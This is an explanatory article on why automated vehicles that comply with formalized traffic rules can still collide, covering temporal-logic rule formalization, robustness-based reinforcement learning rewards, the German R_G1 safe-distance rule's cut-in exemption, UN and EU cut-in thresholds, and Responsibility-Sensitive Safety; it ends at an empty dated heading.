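# Collisions and hazards that full compliance with traffic rules leaves uncovered

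## Traffic rules, rule-based rewards and risk

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that software drives for all or part of a journey. The software detects what is around the vehicle, predicts how other road users will move, and picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point along it. Engineers call the vehicle whose trajectory is in question the ego vehicle. Building traffic law into the software lets other road users predict what the vehicle will do, and lets investigators check its conduct against a published text after a crash. But obeying the rules doesn't guarantee that nobody gets hurt, and how much risk the rules seem to leave uncovered depends a good deal on what counts as a rule.

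### Specific rules and open norms

A specific rule has a condition that an observer can check, such as a number on a sign or the colour of a light, while an open norm demands care without saying what that care consists of. The speed section of the German road code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), or StVO, contains both. Section 3(3) sets a limit of 50 km/h in built-up areas, even under the most favourable circumstances. Section 3(1) requires drivers to suit their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather, and to their own abilities, vehicle and load. A police officer can establish a breach of the 50 km/h limit with a radar gun, but somebody has to decide what speed would have suited the conditions before a breach of section 3(1) can be established.

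Other traffic laws also mix specific rules with open norms. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty usually called the Vienna Convention, commits its members to keep their national road rules in line with it. Article 10 is a specific rule that bars drivers on a two-way road with four or more lanes from using the lanes on the oncoming half. Article 13 is an open norm that requires drivers to pay constant regard to the circumstances, so that they can stop within their range of vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. In California, Justia's *CA Veh Code § 22349* (2024) sets a specific general maximum of 65 miles per hour. Justia's *CA Veh Code § 22350* (2024), the "basic speed law", is an open norm that forbids any speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road.

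The boundary moves as lawmakers and courts turn parts of open norms into numbers. The StVO requires a "sufficient" distance to the side when overtaking, and sets it at 1.5 metres in town and 2 metres outside for cars passing pedestrians and cyclists. It also allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, report that German courts have set this difference at 10 km/h for trucks. The paper uses the same figure for cars because it has no better one.

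Traffic law also includes open norms that supplement or override the specific rules. In *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law*, Prakken (2017) finds two roles for the Dutch ban on causing danger on the road. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and it serves as an unwritten exception to the specific rules when following them would cause danger. German law has a written exception of this kind in section 11(3) of the StVO, which requires drivers who have priority to give it up if the traffic situation calls for it.

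### From legal text to formula

A planner cannot test a trajectory against the legal text of German traffic rules, so researchers rewrite the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a set time. A computer can check a trajectory against these formalized rules.

Esterle and colleagues describe the translation step by step. They split the legal text into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what must then be true). They collect the exceptions scattered through the code and add the negation of each one to the premise. Then they break everything down into labels that software can compute from positions, speeds and a map. The finished rule has the form

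G(premise ⇒ conclusion)

where G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment. The German duty to keep right comes out roughly as: always, if traffic is not dense, and the road is not in a built-up area, and it does not have three or more lanes in one direction, then the car is in the rightmost lane.

Much of the legal judgement goes into defining the labels. "Dense traffic", for example, becomes a condition that at least a certain number of vehicles are closer than a certain distance, and somebody has to choose both figures because the law doesn't specify them.

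Signal temporal logic is the variant of temporal logic that matters most for training. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, and its operators can have time limits, as in "the car stops within the next five seconds".

### Robustness

Signal temporal logic can give a trajectory a score, called robustness, as well as a pass or fail. Robustness is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative when it violates the rule, and its magnitude grows with the trajectory's distance from the borderline.

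A 50 km/h speed limit can be written as the inequality 50 − v ≥ 0, where v is the speed in km/h. Its robustness at any moment is 50 − v, which is +6 at 44 km/h and −3 at 53 km/h. The robustness of a compound statement is calculated from the robustness of its parts. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, "always" takes the smallest value over the whole period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

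Suppose a car's speed at four successive moments is 44, 48, 53 and 47 km/h. Its margins below a 50 km/h limit are +6, +2, −3 and +3. The robustness of "always at or below 50" is the smallest margin, −3, however large the others are. If the third reading had been 49, the robustness would have been +1.

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse for real driving, where adherence comes in degrees and a driver may reasonably exceed the speed limit briefly to get round an obstacle. Robustness captures these degrees by measuring distance from a legal boundary, but it does so in the units of that boundary, so a margin of 3 km/h and a margin of 3 metres are not comparable until someone picks a scale for each.

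### Robustness as a reward

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and it gradually adjusts its behaviour to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. A rule-based reward is computed from compliance with traffic rules. The crudest version is a fixed penalty for each moment of speeding. Robustness gives a finer signal because it distinguishes a near miss from a gross violation.

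If the reward at each moment is the current margin, a car that briefly speeds can collect more reward than one that never does. A car that drives at 30, 30, 53 and 30 km/h collects 20 + 20 − 3 + 20 = 57 (ignoring the discount on later rewards), while a car that holds a lawful 49 throughout collects 4. Using the robustness of the whole trip avoids this, because the speeding car then scores −3 and the lawful one +1. But that score depends on the past, and standard learning methods assume that the present state contains everything the reward depends on. A car now doing 47 km/h may have a trip score of +1 or −3, depending on what it did a minute ago.

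*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes this difficulty and the usual remedies, which include allowing only simple formulas and feeding the learner its own recent history, which becomes unmanageable for rules that span long periods. The paper's method compiles the formula into a small automaton with a clock, which stores just enough of the past to make the reward well defined. In simulation, it satisfied long-horizon specifications more often than earlier methods did. The method maximizes the probability of satisfying the rule rather than average robustness, because a policy could achieve high average robustness by satisfying the rule with a huge margin on a few runs while breaking it on many others.

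Huang and colleagues applied robustness to three rules for German motorways, ranked in this order: keep a safe distance, stay in the rightmost lane where a sign bans overtaking, and don't drive faster than the traffic to the left. They used the rules' robustness to train a critic, the part of a learning system that estimates how well things will go from a given situation onwards. A conventional motion planner then uses the critic's estimate as its cost. A planner that looks only two seconds ahead can legally start to overtake a long truck and then reach a no-overtaking sign with no room to move back. A critic that has learned where such situations lead can steer the planner away while there is still space. A rule-based reward can therefore help prevent violations as well as punish them, at least where someone has written down the rule.

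In most driving research, the rule term is only one part of the reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and finds that most designers add them together, with or without weights. Whether the rule term could also serve as the safety term depends on which rules it contains.

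### Which rules researchers formalize

Researchers have turned only a small share of the traffic code into rewards or formal rules. Abouelazm and colleagues found rewards for staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit, holding a minimum headway, respecting right of way and turning from the correct lane. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) surveyed the wider field in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* and reported that most work covers a subset such as motorway driving or basic traffic signals. Esterle and colleagues cover speed, lane choice, overtaking, following distance and priority on dual carriageways, but leave out pedestrians, cyclists and limited visibility. Motorways and dual carriageways are sensible places to start, but they also have the fewest pedestrians.

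The largest of these efforts appears in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), where a team working with a vehicle manufacturer and a law firm reports 111 formalized StVO rules for motorway driving. Because the rules contain vague terms, the team wrote two versions of each, one to reliably detect compliance and the other to reliably detect violations. Neither version classifies the behaviour that falls between them. This seems a faithful way to represent vagueness, but a reward function must also assign a number to that behaviour.

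Open norms are mostly missing for the same reason. They set no threshold, so a duty to keep a safe distance leaves open the question, as Manas and colleagues put it, "how safe is safe?" Researchers can sometimes take an answer from case law or from data on how people usually drive. A general duty of care poses a harder problem, because the right behaviour depends on recognizing the kind of situation. Under Dutch law, Prakken writes, a vehicle would have to take into account the state of the road, bus stops, objects that block the view, whether there are footpaths, and whether the street is a busy shopping street. Local knowledge may also matter. One Dutch court remarked that in a city like Amsterdam it is not unusual for cyclists to ride in the dark without lights.

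When engineers formalize an open norm, they tend to narrow it. The StVO requires drivers to keep constant control of their vehicle, which Esterle and colleagues interpret as a limit on the forces that the tyres can transmit to the road. This describes skidding fairly well, but a car with perfect grip can still be going much too fast past a school gate as children are leaving.

### Risk

Risk is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, summed over the harms:

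R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p is the probability of a given harm during some stretch of driving and s is a number for how severe that harm is. In an invented example, a scratched bumper has severity 1 and a serious injury has severity 1,000, and an ego vehicle drives at 45 km/h down two streets with a limit of 50 km/h. On the first street, which is wide and empty, the chance of a scratch is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a serious injury is 1 in 10 million, so the risk is 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002. On the second street, parked vans line the kerb beside a school. The chance of a scratch is 2 in 10,000 and the chance of a serious injury is 1 in 100,000, so the risk is 0.0002 + 0.01 = 0.0102, about fifty times as high.

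The robustness of the speed limit is +5 on both streets. A reward built on it would therefore encourage slowing down by the same amount on each, although the car needs to slow down on only one.

Many safety rewards also fail to measure risk in this sense. The simplest design that Abouelazm and colleagues describe is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalizes a low-speed bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers account for severity by scaling the penalty with the square of the vehicle's speed. Others penalize a short time-to-collision (the time left before impact if both parties keep their current course and speed), which warns the learner before a collision happens.

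A direct measure of risk has its own weaknesses. It requires probabilities, which for rare events are guesses with wide error bars, and a decision about how to weigh minor damage against injuries. Checking whether a car was speeding requires neither, so two people who disagree about the probabilities and the weighting can still agree on whether the car broke the limit.

### How a compliant vehicle can still collide

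The most familiar hazard for a fully compliant vehicle is another road user breaking a rule. For example, the ego vehicle has priority and enters a junction at a lawful speed, but a driver on the side road runs the stop sign. Manas and colleagues note that planners usually rely on predictions that others will comply, so a vehicle may be unprepared for such a violation. Some researchers have trained networks to predict violations from early signs, such as a car approaching a stop line too fast.

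A collision can also happen because the rules permit dangerous exposure. A car passing parked vans at 45 km/h can be within every numerical limit and still be unable to stop if a child steps out five metres ahead. The speed limit is a maximum for a whole class of roads and does not account for what is at a particular kerb at a given moment.

Sometimes no specific rule describes the hazard. If a ball rolls into the road from between two cars, a driving instructor would tell a pupil to brake because a child may follow it. That instruction comes from experience rather than from a rule with a checkable condition.

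Real collisions often involve both a violation by another road user and a danger that the car's own rules allowed. An adult who walks out from behind a van and is hit by a car doing 45 km/h has broken the *Convention on Road Traffic*, which forbids pedestrians to step onto the carriageway without care, but the car's rules also allowed it to pass the van at that speed.

Such a vehicle is arguably not compliant, because the StVO requires all road users to behave so that they neither harm nor endanger anyone. The *Convention on Road Traffic* also requires them to avoid any behaviour likely to endanger people. If these open norms count as rules, a careless driver is never fully compliant, and the collisions that full compliance leaves uncovered are nearly all ones that no careful driver could have prevented. Similarly, under California's *Vehicle Code section 22351*, as published by Public.law,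 a speed within the limit is lawful "unless clearly proved" to violate the basic speed law, so keeping to the posted limit creates only a presumption in the driver's favour.

The objection is legally correct but does little to help an engineer. A vehicle can obey a command not to endanger anyone only if it can estimate danger, so whoever programs this open norm first needs something like a measure of risk, which the traffic code does not contain. The rules that software can check today, and that designers can turn into rewards, are overwhelmingly the specific ones.

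From here on, "full compliance" means compliance with the specific, formalizable rules. A fully compliant vehicle may still have broken an open norm, and its operator may still be liable in negligence. Safe distance is a borderline case. Under the StVO, drivers must, as a rule, keep a gap large enough to stop behind a vehicle that brakes suddenly. This is worded as an open norm, but engineers have since given it a formula that a computer can check, so it counts here as a formalizable rule.

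## The German safe-distance rule and a car that cuts in

Section 4(1) of the StVO, the rule on following distance, does not specify a distance. The German accident insurer BGN calls its wording rather unspecific and mentions the rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 metres at 108 km/h. An automated vehicle's planner needs a distance it can compute and a test it can run at every moment, and a formalized rule known as R_G1 provides both. R_G1 also exempts the vehicle from keeping that distance in the moments after another car cuts in. During that exemption, the vehicle can rear-end the other car without breaking R_G1.

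### The safe distance

In 2020 Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, published R_G1 as one of nine rules for German motorways. They drew on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Rearranged slightly, their safe distance is

d_safe = v_e² / 2b_e − v_o² / 2b_o + v_e · t_d

where v_e and v_o are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the other vehicle ahead of it, b_e and b_o are the hardest braking that each can manage, and t_d is the ego vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance and the second is the other vehicle's. The third is the ground that the ego vehicle covers before its brakes act. With a gap larger than d_safe, both vehicles can brake to a standstill without touching.

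The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking and reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the other, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For two cars both travelling at 60 km/h, this gives a safe distance of about 5.7 metres, compared with 30 metres under the rule of thumb. Most of the difference comes from the reaction time, which can be much shorter for a computer than for a person. Even with this lenient distance, only 63% of the more than 2,500 human-driven vehicles they tested complied with R_G1. The vehicles came mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

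### The rule clause by clause

R_G1 places the safe distance inside a temporal-logic formula. With shortened labels, it is:

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, t_c]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⇒ safe_distance )

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". The rest reads as follows:

- **G** applies the rule at every moment, and the ego vehicle has to satisfy it with respect to every other vehicle within sensor range.
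- **same_lane ∧ in_front** means that the two vehicles share at least one lane and that the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper.
- **cut_in** means that the other vehicle is straddling two lanes, one of which is the ego vehicle's, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's side.
- **cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)** picks out the start of the manoeuvre. P refers to the previous time step, so the other vehicle is cutting in now and was not a moment ago.
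- **O[0, t_c]** means "at some point in the last t_c seconds". With ¬ in front of it, the clause requires that no cut-in by this vehicle began in that time.
- **⇒ safe_distance** means that if all of the above holds, the gap must be larger than d_safe.

Maierhofer and colleagues set t_c, a user-defined parameter, to 3 seconds, so the premise of the rule is false for 3 seconds after a car starts to cross the line. An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so during that time the ego vehicle satisfies R_G1 however small the gap is.

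The paper also gives each rule in plain language so that lawyers can check it, and the plain version of R_G1 is narrower than the formula. It covers only a cut-in that *causes* the ego vehicle to lose its safe distance, and it requires the vehicle to recover that distance within t_c. The formula does not test for the cause, so a car that merges well outside the safe distance also suspends the duty to keep a safe distance, and the ego vehicle may then close up on it. The formula also does not restrict what the ego vehicle does in the meantime, so a vehicle that accelerates still complies with R_G1 until the three seconds are up.

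### A cut-in at eight metres

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car doing 25 m/s (90 km/h) starts to cross into its lane 8 metres ahead. Let both be able to brake at 8 m/s², and let the ego vehicle need half a second to react. The safe distance is then

d_safe = 900/16 − 625/16 + 30 × 0.5 ≈ 32 metres.

The values that Maierhofer and colleagues chose would give about 24 metres. The gap is far too short by either figure, and R_G1 excuses it in both cases.

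If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it closes the gap at 5 m/s and hits the other car after 1.6 seconds, 1.4 seconds before the exemption ends. The ego vehicle does not violate R_G1 before the impact. It does not violate the rule at the impact either, because the other car's rear bumper is then no longer ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper, so a second part of the rule's premise fails.

The ego vehicle could easily have avoided this crash. The gap shrinks by 2.5 metres during its half-second reaction time, which leaves 5.5 metres in which to lose 5 m/s of closing speed. That takes braking of 5² / (2 × 5.5) ≈ 2.3 m/s², less than a third of the car's maximum. The rules permit this braking but don't require it. R_G2 forbids braking harder than 2 m/s² without a reason, but it makes an exception when the ego vehicle has lost its safe distance.

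The three-second deadline does give the ego vehicle some reason to brake. To restore its safe distance by the time the exemption ends, it would have to brake steadily at a little over 3 m/s² after reacting, which is more than enough to avoid the crash. A planner that looks three seconds ahead and tries to comply at that point will therefore probably behave well, but only if it assumes that the cars will not have collided by then. If a simulation stops at the moment of contact, it never reaches the deadline and records the run as compliant even though it ended in a crash.

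A court would judge an ego vehicle that drove on regardless differently, because the StVO forbids endangering others. But that prohibition is an open norm and isn't among the nine rules.

### Why the exemption is there

Without the exemption, any driver could put the ego vehicle in breach by cutting in front of it. The robustness of an "always" rule is its lowest value over the whole trip. In the example, the gap is 24 metres shorter than the safe distance, so this one merge would keep the trip's score at −24 or lower, however well the ego vehicle drove before and after it. An investigator could learn very little about the vehicle's conduct from such a score.

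The effect on a learning system could be even worse. It would be penalized for another driver's action and would learn to avoid the penalty. It might stay so far back that nobody could merge close in front of it, or brake hard to restore the gap at once, which would endanger whoever is behind. Giving the ego vehicle a few seconds to open the gap smoothly seems clearly right as a rule about distance. The rule has to specify a time, though three seconds may not be the best choice.

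While the distance rule does not apply, none of the other eight rules in the set covers a collision with a car that has just merged. Those rules deal with braking, speed, traffic flow, stopping, overtaking on the right, turning and reversing, emergency lanes, and vehicles joining from a ramp.

Reimann, Mansion and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, also formalize the dangerous cut-in, but as a situation to look for. ISO 34502, a standard for evaluating the safety of automated driving, lists cut-ins among the foreseeable disturbances in which a vehicle should avoid a collision, or at least limit an unavoidable one. Their formulas require a stretch of driving without danger, followed by a disturbance. Engineers can use them to find such moments in driving logs, or to search in simulation for cases that a vehicle handles badly. Such a test would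 begin at about the point where R_G1 stops applying.

### Collision thresholds in the UN and EU rules

UN Regulation 157 governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering within its lane at up to 130 km/h. Its distance rule has an exemption much like the one in R_G1. Above 60 km/h, the system must keep the following distance required by national law, which in Germany is set by section 4(1). If a car cuts in and disrupts that distance, the system must restore it at the next opportunity. It should do so without harsh braking unless there is an emergency, because when one car brakes hard, each car behind it may have to brake harder still.

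Alongside this exemption, however, the regulation has a separate duty about collisions. Under paragraph 5.2.5.2, the system must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in whenever

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

TTC is the time-to-collision, counted from the moment the intruding vehicle's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking, and v_rel is the closing speed. The intruding vehicle must also hold a steady speed lower than the ego vehicle's, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

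The formula follows from the physics of braking. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v_rel² / (2 × 6) metres to lose its closing speed. Dividing that distance by v_rel gives a time-to-collision, and the extra 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes reach full force.

With a closing speed of 5 m/s, the threshold is 5/12 + 0.35 ≈ 0.77 seconds, or a gap of just under 4 metres. In the example, the time-to-collision is 1.6 seconds when the other car first touches the line. Even if its wheel takes another half second to get 30 cm across, 1.1 seconds remain, which is still above the threshold. If the car's drift towards the line was visible early enough, a lane-keeping system that held its speed and crashed would fail Regulation 157 while satisfying R_G1. R_G1 comes from Germany's road code, and Germany also submitted the rationale for the UN's cut-in requirement, according to an index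 of regulatory documents, GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020).

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, has a rule of the same form. It assumes 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and 0.3 seconds to build up to 6 m/s². Since the car is already slowing during the build-up, only half of that time counts as delay, and the threshold for the example falls to about 0.67 seconds. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the regulation assumes gentler braking of 2.4 m/s², which raises the threshold to 1.2 seconds. A shuttle bus with standing passengers would have to avoid this collision only if the other car's wheel got 30 cm past the line within about 0.4 seconds of touching it. The German Federal Motor Transport Authority's page *Test Scenarios* describes the cut-in relation in national legislation as mathematically identical.

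In *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, Elli and Weast (2021) criticized these thresholds while the cut-in clause was still a draft. They objected that the 30 cm trigger is arbitrary and leaves out many everyday dangers, because a vehicle that tracks the sideways speed of its neighbours can recognize a cut-in well before a wheel crosses the line. They added that when a car cuts in very close, braking may not be enough and the ego vehicle may have to steer away. Their objection to the trigger seems fair, although both worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, Intel and its driving subsidiary Mobileye, and recommended Mobileye's own safety model as the remedy.

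A threshold also divides collisions into those the vehicle must avoid and those it need not, which a measure of risk would not do. If the other car cuts in only 3 metres ahead, the time-to-collision is 0.6 seconds, so the cut-in clause does not require the ego vehicle to avoid the crash. By braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds, the ego vehicle could still reduce the impact speed from 5 m/s to about 3.2 m/s and the impact energy by 60%. Regulation 157 covers such cases through a general duty to minimize risks to occupants and other road users, which is another open norm.

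Still, the cut-in clause is a specific rule that needs only speeds, positions and a clock, all of which R_G1 already uses. An engineer could therefore add it to the set and make it apply during the three seconds when the distance rule is off. The worked cut-in example shows a gap in one set of rules but does not prove that every set must have it. However, the clause comes from vehicle-approval regulations, so a team that formalizes only the traffic code will not find it.

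### R_G1 as a training reward

Huang and colleagues ranked R_G1 first among their three rules because it relates most directly to avoiding collisions. Their experiment shows what a reward built on R_G1 does in practice and how much collision avoidance it leaves to other parts of the system.

A critic usually works alongside an actor, a second neural network that chooses what to do. An untrained actor behaves randomly, and on a motorway it tends to leave the road before it has learned anything. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the actor with an existing motion planner. Every half second, the planner generates candidate trajectories for the next 2 seconds. It discards those that the car could not physically drive or that would end in a collision, then uses the critic's estimate to choose among the rest.

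The experiments used 100 scenarios from the highD recordings. None of these contained a no-overtaking sign, so the researchers added one to each at a random point between 100 and 350 metres along the road. Each rule had a separate training phase of 20,000 steps, with a reward that combined the robustness of that rule, with a weight of 10, and progress towards the destination, with a weight of 8. A car nearing its goal has fewer steps left in which to collect reward, so without the progress term the critic would have learned to assign a low value to arrival. Because each rule had its own phase and reward, the ranking played no visible part in the experiments.

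The results are mixed:

| Rule | How well the critic predicted future reward | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Safe distance (R_G1) | Improved steadily, to about 0.9 where 1 is perfect | Fell from about 300 to 150 early on, then levelled off |
| No overtaking | Improved slowly | Rose from near 0 to about 300 |
| Not faster than traffic to the left | Erratic | Peaked at about 250, then fluctuated |

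The fall in reward for R_G1 is a concern because this rule matters most for safety. Huang and colleagues suggest early overfitting as a possible cause. They attribute the erratic results for the third rule to the number of interactions between vehicles that the critic had to learn.

They also drew heat maps of the road to compare the trained critic's estimates with those of a baseline that checks only whether the rule is currently satisfied. With a no-overtaking sign at 300 metres, the baseline's values begin to drop at 250 metres and the critic's at about 230, earlier in the left lane than in the right. The critic's values therefore drop about 20 metres sooner, which is less than a second at motorway speed. For R_G1, the critic assigns low values to larger areas behind other vehicles, and these areas extend into the neighbouring lanes. This could help with cut-ins, because a planner that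 uses these values would be less likely to drive close behind a car in the next lane that might move over.

Huang and colleagues conclude from the critic's accuracy, the average rewards and the heat maps that the method outperforms the baseline, particularly on R_G1 and the no-overtaking rule. They report neither a collision rate nor the number of rule violations with and without the critic, so it is hard to tell whether the car drove more safely or even broke fewer rules.

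Their system would probably have handled the cut-in at 8 metres. Holding speed leads to an impact after 1.6 seconds, inside the planner's 2-second horizon, so the planner would have rejected that option as long as it predicted the other car's path correctly. The rejection would have come from the collision check, which is part of the planner and not of the reward. Huang and colleagues do not state a value for t_c. If it was 3 seconds, as in the original rule, R_G1 would have given no penalty for the gap before the crash. Without the collision check, the only reasons to brake would then have been the deadline at the end of the exemption and the progress reward lost in a crash. The experiment therefore tests how a rule-based reward guides a planner that already rejects options with a predicted collision. It does not test what the reward would achieve alone.

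Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich, who co-authored both the original R_G1 paper and the training experiment, has kept this division in later work. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a language model to propose driving manoeuvres, then computes which positions and speeds the car could reach with each one. A manoeuvre passes only if the car can complete it while satisfying the formalized traffic rules and, as a separate condition, staying out of any space another road user is predicted to occupy.

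## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and collisions without blame

A planner that rejects every trajectory with a predicted collision can still crash if another driver does something it failed to predict. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, tries to solve this problem with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that specifies road users' duties to one another. Elli and Weast later recommended RSS as a remedy for the EU's cut-in thresholds. The 2017 paper proves that no two road users collide if all of them follow the RSS rules. If someone breaks the rules, a vehicle that follows them may still crash, but it will not be to blame.

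The Mobileye researchers wanted a proof of safety because road testing takes too long. They estimate that human drivers cause about one death per million hours, and they think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take some 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning code would mean driving those miles again.

### Five rules and a safe distance

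RSS starts from five common-sense rules. Drivers should not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on their right of way when someone fails to yield it. They should take care where they can't see, and they should avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present their formal version of these rules as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others.

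The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. Like the safe distance in R_G1, it leaves both cars room to brake to a standstill, but it also allows for the rear car accelerating before it starts to brake:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum allowed acceleration during that time. After that time, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder. b_max is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

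Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the subject for logicians, gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. For two cars both doing 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is

d_min = 9 + 0.09 + 117 − 56.3 ≈ 70 metres.

With the values Maierhofer and colleagues chose, the formula in R_G1 gives about 11 metres for the same two cars. Most of the difference comes from the braking figures. Hasuo's values let the rear car brake half as hard as the front car, while R_G1's values have the two brake almost equally hard. The RSS proof works with either set, so it doesn't show which gap is right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the parameters. They point out that with an infinite b_max, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible.

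RSS defines a safe distance to the side in a similar way. A situation counts as dangerous only when the gap is too short in both directions at once, because two cars that are close in one direction pass each other harmlessly all the time. Once a situation becomes dangerous, each car owes a "proper response", which depends on how the danger arose:

- If the gap along the road was the last to become unsafe, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder, after its response time, until the gap is safe again.
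- If the gap to the side was the last to become unsafe, both cars must stop moving towards each other sideways.
- If the cars are heading towards each other in one lane, both must brake, and the car going the wrong way must brake harder.

The proper response can run as a backup to other driving software. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the ordinary driving system controls the vehicle until the RSS condition fails. A simple backup controller then carries out the proper response and returns control once the gap is comfortably safe.

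### Why nobody collides if everyone complies

The proof considers two cars at a time, starting when they are a safe distance apart. They cannot collide without first entering a dangerous situation. When they enter one, both cars begin their proper responses, and the safe distance is long enough for those responses to prevent a collision. The cars are then either safe again or stopped, and the same argument applies from there.

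Extending the proof from two cars to a whole road requires that the responses never conflict. Each response limits the car's acceleration, so a car that obeys the strictest limit satisfies all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a duty to speed up a little whenever somebody approaches fast from behind. This could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and the proof would then have to consider all the vehicles together. The basic response therefore leaves that duty out, although an attentive driver might well speed up.

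The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **The physical bounds hold.** No front car brakes harder than b_max, and no rear car accelerates by more than a while it is responding. Hasuo's example of an event outside the bounds is a comet that stops the front car dead.
- **The cars start at a safe distance.** The proof offers nothing to a pair that begins too close.
- **The vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly.** Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors separately, through redundant sensors and a statistical argument. The theorem covers planning only.
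- **Everyone else complies too.** As *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes, the constraints have to bind all the traffic participants as well as the ego vehicle.

Later work has made the mathematics more secure but still relies on the last assumption. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks the proof by computer for two cars in one lane, both when one follows the other and when they meet head-on. It also proves that the safe distance is the shortest possible, because with any smaller gap some behaviour within the bounds ends in a collision. The computer-checked proof does not cover a car that cuts in. Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement for future research because a car can drift left and then right without stopping in between, whereas it must stop to change from forward to reverse.

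Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, wanted to guarantee progress as well as safety, since cars that never move are safe. In their protocol, cars move on a grid and take turns, with the car in front going first. Each car must always be able to brake safely to a stop, and must leave every other car able to do the same. If two cars want the same space, priority goes to the one that has waited longer. Cai and colleagues prove that no cars collide if all of them follow the protocol, and that in sparse traffic every car eventually arrives. They ran 100 simulations on each of three maps and saw no collisions, though on the two city maps fewer than half the cars reached their destinations in the time allowed.

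This stronger guarantee requires much more restrictive conditions. Cars must share their intentions without communication errors, every junction must have traffic lights, and no road may have more than two lanes in one direction. There must be no pedestrians or cyclists, and sensors must be free of errors. A city could perhaps impose such a protocol on a fleet of identical vehicles on closed roads, but vehicles on public streets also encounter people who haven't agreed to follow it.

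### When somebody does not comply

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car in the middle of a busy highway, surrounded by other cars. If one of them swerves into it, it cannot get out of the way. They argue that driving on any highway with more than two lanes leads to this position, and that forbidding cars from being in it would mean "staying in the parking lot". They therefore aim for a vehicle that never causes an accident and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

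The fifth rule covers those mistakes. If another car fails to make its proper response, the ego vehicle must perform a manoeuvre that avoids the collision and restores a safe distance, if one exists. The manoeuvre has to work on the assumption that the other car carries on as it is, and it must respect the ego vehicle's duties to everybody else.

The fifth rule covers the case that R_G1 leaves out when it suspends the distance rule after a cut-in. When a car cuts in 8 metres ahead, the distance to the side is the last to become unsafe, so the basic response requires only that the ego vehicle not drift towards that car. But moderate braking would prevent the crash, and the fifth rule requires it. If the ego vehicle held its speed and hit the other car, RSS would treat both as responsible.

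The fifth rule applies only after a situation has become dangerous and the other party has already responded wrongly. Like the UN cut-in clause, it doesn't require the ego vehicle to soften an impact it cannot avoid.

### Los Angeles, 26 July 2026

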